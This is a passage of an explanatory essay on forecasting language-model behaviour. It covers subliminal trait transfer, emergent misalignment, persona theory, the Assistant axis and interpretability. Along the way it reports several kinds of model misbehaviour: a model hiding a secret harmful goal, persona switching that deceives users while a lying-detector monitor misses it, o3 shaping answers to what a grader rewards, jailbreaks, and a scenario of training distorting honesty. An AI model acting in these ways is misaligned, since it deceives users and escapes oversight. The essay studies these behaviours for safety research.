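Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts, including ones that did not ask for anything harmful, could still bring out broad misalignment in inoculated models. The models trained on educational insecure code showed a similar weakness. A model can therefore look safer in a test with the default prompt than it will be in a product with different instructions. Tan and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning, whereas in reinforcement learning a prompt that requests bad behaviour also changes which responses the model produces.

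### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In the experiments discussed so far, a careful reader could have found the relevant pattern in the data, at least in retrospect. Subliminal learning is harder to guard against. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can acquire a trait from another model's output even when that output has no meaningful connection to the trait.

In the usual experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, ask it to continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything but numbers. They then fine-tune a "student", a copy of the original model without the instruction, on about 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student answers "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

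Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen when the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀. Suppose that the teacher has changed by one small step, Δ, in the direction that lowers some loss, such as the loss on statements about loving cats. Let J be the table, called a Jacobian, of how much each of the model's outputs on the student's training inputs changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

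Δₛ = α × JᵀJΔ,

where α is the learning rate. To see whether the student is moving in the same direction as the teacher, take the dot product of the two steps:

Δ · Δₛ = α × ‖JΔ‖².

The right-hand side is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it cannot be negative. The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or stays where it was if the teacher's change had no effect on these outputs. To a first approximation, copying the teacher can only lower the student's loss on cats or leave it the same. This argument holds whatever the training inputs are about.

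A model with just two weights, a and b, shows why the starting point matters. The strength of its liking for cats is a, its number output is a + b, and both weights start at zero. The teacher comes to like cats more, so its a rises to 0.1, which raises its number output to 0.1. A student trained by gradient descent to match that output raises both weights to 0.05. It now likes cats half as much as the teacher does, without having seen anything about cats. A different model, whose number output is b − a, would match 0.1 by raising b to 0.05 and lowering a to −0.05, and would end up liking cats less. Real networks have billions of weights, and unrelated networks connect their weights to their outputs in different ways, so a step that copies one output has no reliable effect on another.

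The theorem covers only one small step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) emphasises that it does not guarantee that later steps will stay aligned with the teacher's change. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a similar one-step result and adds that the alignment weakens when the student can copy only a few outputs.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) followed the effect through a full training run with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned to copy only the other three outputs, on images of random noise. It then classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, compared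 with about 10% for guessing.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora measured whether the update that copied the teacher would also improve digit recognition. It did in about 78% of steps, although the directions for copying the teacher and for improving digit recognition were almost at right angles. When they removed the small part of each update that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the three outputs as well as before. A weak but persistent alignment between the two directions evidently caused the transfer.

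In language models, the effect is more fragile than the theorem might suggest, and occurs mainly when the teacher and student share their starting weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts a model's internal numbers in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift because it makes the teacher's lists easier to predict. In their tests, such shifts reliably helped a Qwen model predict its own trait-influenced number lists. The corresponding shifts in an Olmo model made Qwen's lists harder to predict, so training on those lists would not push an Olmo student towards them. Shifts did carry over between two Olmo models with a common origin.

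The signal also depends on details that look irrelevant to a reader. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the teacher's responses or paraphrasing the text destroys the signal.

The method of fine-tuning may matter most in practice. Researchers usually produce the effect in open models with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. The effect disappeared when Blank and colleagues trained all the weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect usually needed the same system prompt in training and testing. In one experiment, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training and in 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

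This is consistent with the theorem, which gives the direction of a single training step but no minimum size. A developer who trains a model on a related model's output cannot rule out hidden traits by reading or filtering that output, especially when using LoRA. But a forecaster cannot conclude from the theorem alone that any hidden traits will be strong enough to notice.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to detoxify

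In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case in which removing openly objectionable text from the training data made the final model worse. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a small language model, on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus between 0% and 25% text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. They then applied several methods for reducing toxicity and used an automatic rater to score the models' continuations of provocative text from 0 to 100.

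| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, no 4chan text | Toxicity, 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Preference tuning | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before treatment, a model that had learned from 4chan was more toxic than one that had not, as the simple bridge principle predicts. After every treatment, it was less toxic than the other model. The difference was slight for supervised fine-tuning and large for steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from a direction associated with toxicity as it writes.

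Strong steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, particularly the one trained on 4chan. It is fairer to compare the 4chan model under weak steering with the clean model under strong steering. On the test in the table, the 4chan model was less toxic (16.3 against 19.8) and predicted ordinary text better. On a second set of provocative prompts, however, the clean model was less toxic (13.3 against 20.1). The advantage of the toxic data depends partly on the test and on how much general ability a developer is willing to give up.

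Li and colleagues suggest that a model which has seen few toxic posts represents toxicity poorly and mixes it up with other things, so suppressing it is difficult and does more damage. In support of this, simple classifiers detected toxicity more accurately from the internal activations of a model trained with 4chan text than from those of a model trained without it. Under steering, toxicity was lowest with about 10% 4chan text and rose again beyond that, though it stayed below the level of the model trained without any.

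These models were tiny by current standards, and those trained with 4chan text saw slightly more text overall. Li and colleagues do not recommend a particular proportion for larger models. But their result may help explain why Tice and colleagues' model trained on stories of misbehaving AI improved so much in post-training. Tice and colleagues' most successful documents often showed an AI considering a harmful action before rejecting it, and a filter that removed every mention of harmful AI would have removed those documents too.

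### Judging a dataset by the alternatives it leaves open

The contents of a dataset's examples are only part of the evidence about what a model will learn from them. It is more useful to ask how the examples differ from the alternatives that the model could have learned, given its starting state.

Suppose a shop wants its assistant to refuse refunds after 30 days and fine-tunes it on 5,000 conversations in which customers ask too late and the assistant declines. The conversations all fit this policy, but they fit equally well with refusing all refunds, refusing whenever a message contains an order number, or putting the shop's interests ahead of the customer's. The shop can exclude the first two by adding conversations in which the assistant approves requests that arrive in time, some of them with order numbers. To exclude the third, it needs conversations in which the assistant's honesty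 costs the shop money, such as one where the assistant tells a customer about a right to compensation the customer has overlooked.

The shop also needs to know what the model does before fine-tuning. If the model's prompt already states the 30-day policy and the model usually follows it, the model would already produce similar refusals, so training on them should change little else. If the prompt leaves the policy out, training has to make the 5,000 refusals more likely in some other way, possibly by making the model generally reluctant to help. If another AI model wrote the conversations, the shop should find out whether it shares an origin with the assistant, because related models can pass on traits that might not be visible in the conversations.

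The shop could check much of this with a small experiment. It would train one copy of the model on the refusals and another on the same requests with different answers, until both fit their examples about equally well. It would then compare the copies on subjects unrelated to refunds and under several system prompts. If only the first copy has become unhelpful elsewhere, the refusals are the likely cause. If both have, the cause is more likely to be fine-tuning itself or something in the prompts, in which case rewriting the refusals would not fix the problem.

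## Describing the model as a character

Anyone who read the shop's 5,000 refusals would form an impression of the employee who wrote them. The employee would seem conscientious if the reader could also see the refund policy, but stingy if nothing explained the refusals. People often judge one another this way, and some researchers think it is also a good way to predict how language models will behave, because the models learned from the writing of many kinds of people.

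According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. It learns to do this because predicting a speech or a forum argument requires some idea of who is speaking. In this account, post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, which is mostly what users interact with. The paper attributes beliefs and aims to the Assistant rather than to the network that simulates it, much as a reader can discuss Hamlet's motives without attributing any to the printed page.

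Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated this view. In 2022 Jacob Andreas described language models as models of agents, and the pseudonymous writer janus described them as simulators. Murray Shanahan and colleagues wrote about chatbots as role players in 2023, and in 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist discussed how little detail the original assistant character had been given.

### What a response implies about its writer

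To predict behaviour on this account, one asks what sort of character would give each training response to its prompt. Training is then expected to make the Assistant more like that character. This bridge principle from data to behaviour covers emergent misalignment, because a programmer who slips a security hole into someone's code unasked is probably careless or ill-disposed. It also covers inoculation prompting, because a programmer who does so on request is following instructions.

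Marks and colleagues describe post-training as an update to a probability distribution over possible Assistants, with each example as evidence. Some invented numbers illustrate the idea. Suppose that the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious and a 99% probability that it is careful. A malicious character writes insecure code unasked half the time, and a careful one does so one time in a thousand. After a single example of unrequested insecure code, Bayes' rule gives

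P(malicious | insecure code) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83.

One example has raised the probability from 1% to about 83%. If the prompt asks for insecure code and both characters comply equally often, the two likelihoods cancel and the probability stays at 1%.

The arithmetic indicates the direction of the change but is a poor guide to its size. A second unrequested example would raise the probability above 99.9%, yet after thousands of such examples GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers to most unrelated questions. One possible reason is that a malicious character need not show its malice in every answer. Gradient descent may also shift a model less far than strict Bayesian updating would.

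Post-training leaves a distribution over characters rather than a single fixed one, so the text of a conversation can shift the Assistant's character further. On this view, a prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests works as a jailbreak because it is strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.

### Signs of a character in behaviour and in the network

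Some of the behavioural evidence is odd. Asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. When Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and it is hard to believe that any part of post-training rewarded it.

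Anthropic even says in *Persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the theory, that it would not know how to train an assistant that was not human-like. But human-like language is weak evidence for this theory in particular, because someone who thought that models only recombine text would also expect "our ancestors" to appear in an answer about sugar. The paperclips are a little more informative because they suggest where a model gets its ideas about AI, although the researchers' opening words had already committed the model to having some secret goal.

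Evidence from inside the network is a better test of whether the model can be described as a character. Researchers have found that the Assistant reuses many of the internal representations the model has for characters in stories, although post-training could have built separate ones. One pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet appears both when the model faces an ethical dilemma and when it reads about a character who faces one. In GPT-4o, a pattern that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters strongly influences emergent misalignment, and researchers can increase or reduce the misbehaviour by adjusting that pattern.

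Two other studies trace such patterns to pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that directions corresponding to character traits form early in pretraining, and that a direction taken from an early checkpoint still changes the same trait in the finished model. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that classifiers detected emotional content as accurately in base models, which have had no post-training, as in their post-trained versions.

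Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may make their theory look stronger than it is, because current methods may find patterns inherited from pretraining more easily than patterns created by post-training. In one study, patterns created by post-training made up less than 1% of those examined, and they often concerned things specific to assistants, such as refusing requests.

### The Assistant axis

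Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, tried to locate the Assistant among other characters in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost, and asked each role 240 questions under five different prompts. For each role, they averaged the model's internal numbers over the responses that stayed in character to get a single list of numbers, or vector. They then looked for the direction along which these vectors differed most.

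In all three models this direction ran from fantastical or theatrical roles, such as bard and ghost, to sober professional ones, such as evaluator and consultant. The models' default behaviour was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant axis as the average vector for default behaviour minus the average vector for the roles.

Shifting a model's internal numbers along the axis changes its behaviour. When Qwen was asked to play an economist and say where it came from, its answer normally named its developer, Alibaba. After a shift along the axis away from the Assistant, its answer was that it had been born in São Paulo. Larger shifts made some models' answers mystical and poetic, whatever the question.

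The axis also exists, at least in part, before post-training. Lu and colleagues took it from post-trained models and applied it to two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". When the base models were moved towards the Assistant end, their completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose. This fits the claim that developers refine a character that the model could already play.

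Models do not reliably stay at the Assistant end of the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, they stayed close to it while helping with code or writing, but drifted away when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the user's latest message predicted a model's position on the axis fairly well, explaining 53% to 77% of the variation, but it poorly predicted the change since the previous turn. For forecasting, what the user has just written is therefore probably more useful than how far the model had already drifted.

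Drift matters because models far from the Assistant end were more willing to answer harmful requests. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, and distance alone does not determine what a character will do: angel and demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon complied more often. To limit drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum, τ, for a model's position on the axis and corrected its internal numbers h whenever they fell below it:

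h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and h · v is the current position. If the minimum is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5. If the position is already 6, the formula changes nothing. Applying the formula at several layers reduced harmful responses to role-play jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

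These are good reasons to think that something in the network corresponds to how closely the model is acting like the Assistant, but they do not show that the character explains everything. The main directions along which roles differed accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in the models' internal numbers during ordinary chats. Since every role came from an instruction to play a part, the axis may also partly measure whether a model is following such an instruction.

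### Behaviour that does not fit a character

Assistants sometimes do things that are hard to imagine any character doing. They have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 despite being able to do advanced mathematics. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it does not, and then apologised and said that it does. Strings of near-gibberish found by automated search can make a model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. A model told to repeat one word many times may eventually produce text that resembles its pretraining data.

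Marks and colleagues argue that most of these cases are compatible with their account. If a character in a novel gets the boiling point of water wrong, the author may not have known it either. Similarly, a network may simulate a knowledgeable Assistant inaccurately. They think the gibberish interferes with the simulation, much as getting a novelist drunk would change how the characters behave.

This may well be right, but it makes the theory harder to test. If we attribute human-like responses to the character and alien ones to a poor portrayal of it, no single response can be evidence against the theory. We need an independent way to tell the two apart. One option is to check whether the network gets the same fact wrong when it writes for other characters. A mistake that appears only in the Assistant's lines would need an explanation other than ignorance.

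### What might lie behind the character

Marks and colleagues ask how exhaustive their account is, meaning whether the system could still surprise a forecaster who knew all of the Assistant's traits, beliefs and aims. They describe two opposing answers.

In the first, the network is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. RLHF Book's *Shoggoths* traces the image to a drawing that a Twitter user posted in December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release. The creature has aims of its own and plays the Assistant only because doing so serves them. Years of good behaviour by the Assistant would then be weak evidence about what the system will do once it has more to gain by abandoning the role.

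In the second picture, the network is like an operating system or a physics engine. It runs a simulation that includes the Assistant, but has no preferences about what the Assistant does. Only the simulated characters plan and want things, so a developer who gets the Assistant's character right has little else to worry about.

Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about nothing after 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice in general and switch to Bob whenever those Olympics come up. Bob really doesn't know what happened, so in the second case the system deceives its users although neither character is dishonest. A monitor that looks for internal signs of a character lying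 might miss this.

One experiment shows how hard it is to choose between the pictures. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message. In the message, the user offers Claude a task it likes if a coin lands heads and one it dislikes if the coin lands tails, then starts to announce the result. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, Claude was consistently more likely to write the outcome that led to the task it liked, whereas the base model treated the coin as roughly fair.

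A pure simulator in which only the Assistant had changed should not have biased the coin. The result could mean that the network itself has acquired preferences, or that the Assistant's traits have leaked into the other characters it simulates. Post-trained models given text outside the chat format mostly continue it as a base model would, with no sign of separate aims, which is evidence against the first explanation. That evidence is weaker against a shoggoth that carefully hides its aims, because it would behave the same way.

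### Whether the account predicts or only explains

In the online discussion of the essay, one critic objected that the theory could have explained the opposite findings equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious. If GPT-4o had stayed well behaved after training on such code, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred that the programmer was careless. The critic wanted surprising predictions made in advance.

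A co-author of the essay replied that the training examples look deliberate, estimating that about a sixth of them give every user of a computer full access to a file for no apparent reason. The co-author added that the theory has to explain only an increase in malicious behaviour over the original model, not a majority of malicious answers. Adding a careless character to the earlier illustration, again with invented numbers, shows what each side has right.

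| Character | Starting probability | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | After one example | After two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 19% | 56% |
| Careless | 20% | 10% | 78% | 44% |
| Careful | 79% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.02% |

The probability of malice rises after one example, as the author argued, but carelessness is still the better explanation. Malice overtakes carelessness with more examples only because the malicious character was assumed to write bad code more consistently. The rule does not supply these numbers or the list of characters. The critic conceded that the model trained on old bird names was harder to explain away, since a nineteenth-century writer would use those names but few people today would.

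Some of the theory's predictions could clearly fail. If developers train a model to say that it has no system prompt when it does, the rule implies that the model will become more likely to lie about other things. Training it to say that it cannot disclose the prompt should not have this effect. If the two versions did equally well on unrelated tests of honesty, that would count against the theory. The theory also predicts that stories about treacherous AI will make the Assistant worse and stories about well-behaved AI will make it better. The essay cites Tice and colleagues' experiment as evidence for both. The evidence was strong for the good stories, but the effect of the bad ones after post-training depended on when they appeared in pretraining. The rule also covers only prompts and responses, so it cannot explain why spillover, the change in one tendency after training on another, differs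 by training method.

Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tested a less obvious prediction. If the Assistant's possible characters all come from pretraining, a base model should be able to recognise them. Amram secretly told a small Olmo 3 assistant that it wanted to harm the user but should act helpful and honest for now, and had it answer everyday dilemmas, such as what to do with too much change from a cashier. After filtering, the answers looked ordinary. Amram then measured how probable the base model found each answer x after two descriptions of the assistant, one with a secret wish to harm (A) and one neutral (B):

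Λ(x) = ln P(x | A) − ln P(x | B).

A single answer provides little evidence, but the differences add up. Summed over 30 answers, they separated the secretly harmful assistant from an ordinary one with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When asked directly which prompt was behind the answers, the assistant that had written them scored 0.36 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.48. Qwen, a base model from another family, still scored 0.82 on Olmo's answers.

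This was a real prediction and it succeeded, but it tests only part of the theory. The secret wish came from a prompt, so the experiment shows that base models can recognise a character, but not that post-training works by selecting one. Some of the signal was also less specific than it seems. A description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" picked out the answers of an assistant that openly loved owls, so it was probably detecting that the assistant had an unusual prompt. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Amram could also distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship, with a score of 0.88.

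*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports results that are harder for the theory to explain. The researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people, with no AI in them. In some, a helpful character who is told not to do something starts talking about bees, while a dismissive character in the same position talks about crows. When the Assistant was told not to do something in an ordinary chat, it brought up the helpful character's subject in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10%. A system prompt that made the Assistant dismissive reversed the preference. Models can also pick up harmful habits this way. After fine-tuning on 6,000 stories, 100 of which showed a helper giving subtly bad advice after an insult, GPT-4.1 gave such advice to rude users 16% of the time and never to polite users.

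The persona selection model can explain part of this, since the Assistant evidently has something in common with helpful people in stories. But a story about somebody else is not direct evidence about the Assistant, and pretraining probably did not contain a character who responds to prohibitions with facts about bees. *Story Imprinting* suggests that training attaches a behaviour to an internal state, and that the behaviour reappears whenever the model is in a sufficiently similar state. To predict behaviour on this account, a developer would look for characters anywhere in the data who resemble the Assistant, as well as asking what each example implies about it. The resemblance may not be obvious. When two sets of characters differed only in their university, GPT-4.1 took up the habits of those from places like Yale and MIT 50% of the time, and of those from less prestigious universities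 22% of the time.

### Whether heavy reinforcement learning weakens the account

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant character to explain most of an AI assistant's behaviour. First, post-training may mostly draw out abilities that pretraining already produced. Second, a pretrained network can already simulate people who pursue goals, so adapting one of these simulations is an easier way to fit the post-training data than building a new kind of agent.

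Both reasons depend on how much post-training there is and what it rewards. Programs that learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone became superhuman without any characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour does not require a persona. Evidence is mixed on whether post-training gives language models new abilities. They struggle to learn ciphers that are rare in their pretraining data, which suggests that post-training adds little, but small models fine-tuned on hard chess puzzles do seem to acquire new abilities. Marks and colleagues expect their first reason to weaken as post-training grows. Their impression is that the theory did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, but they did not measure this.

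At least one measurement should worry those who describe the model as a character. In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the behaviour of o3 versions from later in reinforcement learning depended much more on what they believed a grader would reward. This could be described as a new trait of the Assistant, a keen interest in grades, but if any disposition that training produces can be redescribed as a trait, the theory rules nothing out. It makes predictions only if traits occur together as they do in human writing, so that a grade-obsessed Assistant also shows the vanity or anxiety of a grade-obsessed student.

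*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes an intermediate case in which long training on difficult tasks gradually distorts a helpful, honest character. The model begins to make convenient exceptions to honesty, and useful habits such as acquiring resources become goals in themselves. The resulting character still derives from the original persona, but it has changed so much that knowing the original would be of limited help in predicting it.

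*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a critical reply to the essay, extends the doubt to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It argues that a human-like character made vastly more intelligent would not develop as a human would, so its values would end up different from a human's. A defender of personas replies that the motives strengthened in post-training should mostly persist, and that if such a system turned on people once it had power, the defect would have been in its character all along. Even if that is true, a forecaster would have to find the defect while the system is still weak.

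### When a description of character is true

The Assistant could be described as only a useful fiction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career on what such a description could mean. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. We can calculate from its physical make-up, or assume that it will work as designed, as we do with an alarm clock. We can also take the intentional stance, which means working out what it ought to believe and want and expecting it to act accordingly. The third method usually works best against a chess computer, because tracing the circuits would take far too long and we can safely assume that the computer wants to win.

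Dennett thought that if this stance predicts a system's behaviour reliably and across many situations, the system really has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argued that such descriptions are more than convenient because they capture real patterns. A pattern is real if it allows a description that is much shorter than a full list of the details and still predicts well, even with some errors. Fodor and other philosophers hold that having a belief requires the right kind of internal state. On their view, findings like the Assistant axis are part of what would make a description of character true, whereas for Dennett they help to explain why it works.

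By Dennett's standard, describing a model as a character can work better for some behaviours than for others. "It answers as though it were the nineteenth century" is a short description that covers a model's replies on many subjects, including some unrelated to the bird names it was trained on. "It is contrary" works much less well for Claude Haiku 4.5, because small changes in the wording of the question determined whether it denied correct sums. A person's character does not depend on such changes, and a forecaster would do better with a list of phrases from the training data.

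Two descriptions of the model's character can fit everything observed so far, just as several motives can fit the same behaviour in Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model. An Assistant that wants to help and one that wants a good grade behave alike until those aims conflict, so only a test that makes them conflict can show which description is better.

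## Explaining behaviour from the model's internal mechanisms

It can be hard to design a test that distinguishes a goal of helping from a goal of getting good grades, particularly if the model can recognise tests. Researchers can also look for the difference inside the network, because two models that behave alike may compute their answers in different ways. They can record every number in the network as it runs, change some of them and run it again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. But researchers still have to work out which numbers matter and what they do.

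### Features, probes and interventions

A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular input. Each neuron holds one of these numbers, and many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

For this reason many researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction in the activations, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, that corresponds to something a person can describe. To find features, researchers usually train a second network to rebuild the activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. They don't specify the features in advance, so this method can find ones they had not thought of.

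Researchers use probes, like those in the Othello experiments, to look for a quantity they chose in advance. Probes can show that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, so researchers also delete or replace part of the activations to see whether the output changes as expected.

While the assistant that hard-codes dates writes its function, a probe might recover the expected answers from its activations. That would be unsurprising, since the assistant has just read the test file. Researchers would learn more by replacing the activations for one answer with those for another. If the assistant then wrote the other answer into its function, they would have good evidence that it was copying.

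### How Claude decides where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have a fixed maximum line width. A model that predicts such text well has to predict the line breaks too. Anyone who knew the objective and the data could therefore expect a good model to learn this, but could not have worked out how it would do so. The model's input is a list of token numbers, which includes neither the number of characters in each token nor an image of the page.

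Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines when to start a new line. Scott Alexander cited this study of geometric operations against the view that models only predict words. In its main example, lines are up to 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. Only eight characters remain, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model starts a new line.

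The model first estimates how many characters the line already has. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, combine the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. The model represents the resulting count as a position on a curve that twists through six dimensions. Ten features cover this curve, each responding to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65. The model represents the width of the earlier lines on a separate, similar curve.

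Other attention heads then rotate one curve against the other so that the two match when the current count is slightly less than the width, that is, when the line is nearly full. One of these heads alone could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate. Finally, the network represents the remaining space and the length of the likely next word in perpendicular directions, so that a simple boundary separates cases where the word fits from cases where it does not.

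To store counts up to 150 along one straight line, the model would have to use enormous numbers or place neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart. A curve avoids this problem and also allows rotation, which needs more than one dimension.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the part of the activations that represents the count with its average value for other counts. This changed whether the model broke the line. Deleting that part had a large effect only where the next token was a line break.

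The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a failure. Some of the counting heads responded to "@@", which appears in records of code changes, where it may make sense to restart the count. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the sentence about aluminium, those heads responded to it there too, and the model no longer reliably predicted the line break. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive pairs were mostly symbols from code. Someone who knew only the training objective could have predicted that the model would be good at breaking lines, but would be unlikely to have guessed that "@@" would disrupt this.

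This success took a lot of work, even on a task that suited the method, since even tiny language models can break lines. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first using only probes and interventions, because they did not know which quantities to look for. Their probes could also have misled them about how the model represents the count. A probe that assumed a straight line predicted the count accurately, with an R² of 0.985, although the model uses a curve. Parts of the process are still unclear, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. Other models may not have the same skill. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that size alone does not determine how well a model predicts line breaks.

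### When a description of the mechanism is true

To say that Haiku compares a count with a width is to describe a short algorithm, although nobody wrote one into the network. Causal abstraction is a definition of when such a description is true. An algorithm is a true description of a network if swapping the network's internal states changes its output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a formal condition, which in slightly simpler notation is

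τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is a change to the network's internal state. ω gives the matching change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The condition is that we get the same result whether we change the network, run it and translate the result with τ, or translate the change with ω and run the algorithm with that change.

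Suppose a network takes three numbers, x, y and z, and outputs their sum. It might add x and y first and then add z, or it might add y and z first. Both methods always give the same answer, so researchers cannot distinguish them by testing the network's behaviour, but they can by swapping values inside it. They pick the part of the network that they think holds x + y and run the network on 1, 2 and 3, which normally gives 6. During this run, they replace that part's value with its value from another run, on 4, 5 and 7. If the part does hold x + y and the network uses it to compute the total, the output changes to 9 + 3 = 12.

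| What the chosen part really holds | Value in the first run | Value swapped in | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 3 | 9 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 5 | 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| x | 1 | 4 | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Nothing that affects the output | – | – | 6 |

An output of 12 supports the description "it adds x and y first". One match could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap with many pairs of inputs and report how often the model's output agrees with the algorithm's. They call this rate interchange intervention accuracy.

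A description can pass this test and still leave out most of the network. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that compares two pairs of inputs, using eight hidden neurons in two layers. For the first pair, one neuron responds when the first input is larger and another when the second is larger. The statement "the first pair matches" is true when these two neurons have equal values. The four neurons in the second layer have no counterpart in the algorithm, yet the algorithm correctly predicts the effect of every relevant swap.

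### The objection that any algorithm will fit

In a real network, x + y may be spread across thousands of neurons. Researchers therefore search for an alignment map, a function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, one of which might hold the sum. A computer adjusts the map until the swaps have the effects the algorithm predicts. A more flexible map can fit more algorithms, so researchers have to decide how much flexibility to allow.

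Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm that solves a task will fit any network that solves it, if there is no limit on the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. The theorem's most important assumptions are that the activations in every layer still identify the input, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

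The adding network shows why this happens. If the activations identify x, y and z, a complicated enough map can recover all three numbers and calculate x + y itself, whether or not the network does. After a swap, the map can calculate the answer the algorithm would give and choose activations that make the network output it. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, so the researchers have learned almost nothing about the network.

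In experiments, flexible maps could even match an algorithm to networks that could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". Flexible maps achieved perfect scores on untrained language models with random weights. One model began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout the model's training.

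Philosophers met this problem decades earlier. Some proposed that a physical system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states, and critics replied that by this definition almost anything runs almost any program. Many philosophers concluded that the definition needed stricter conditions. Most interpretability researchers have similarly allowed only linear maps, which can rotate or stretch the activations but cannot carry out an algorithm of their own. In the mango task, linear maps came close to a perfect score only when the network was fully trained. However, this restriction assumes that networks store information in a linear form, and there is growing evidence that they do not always do so.

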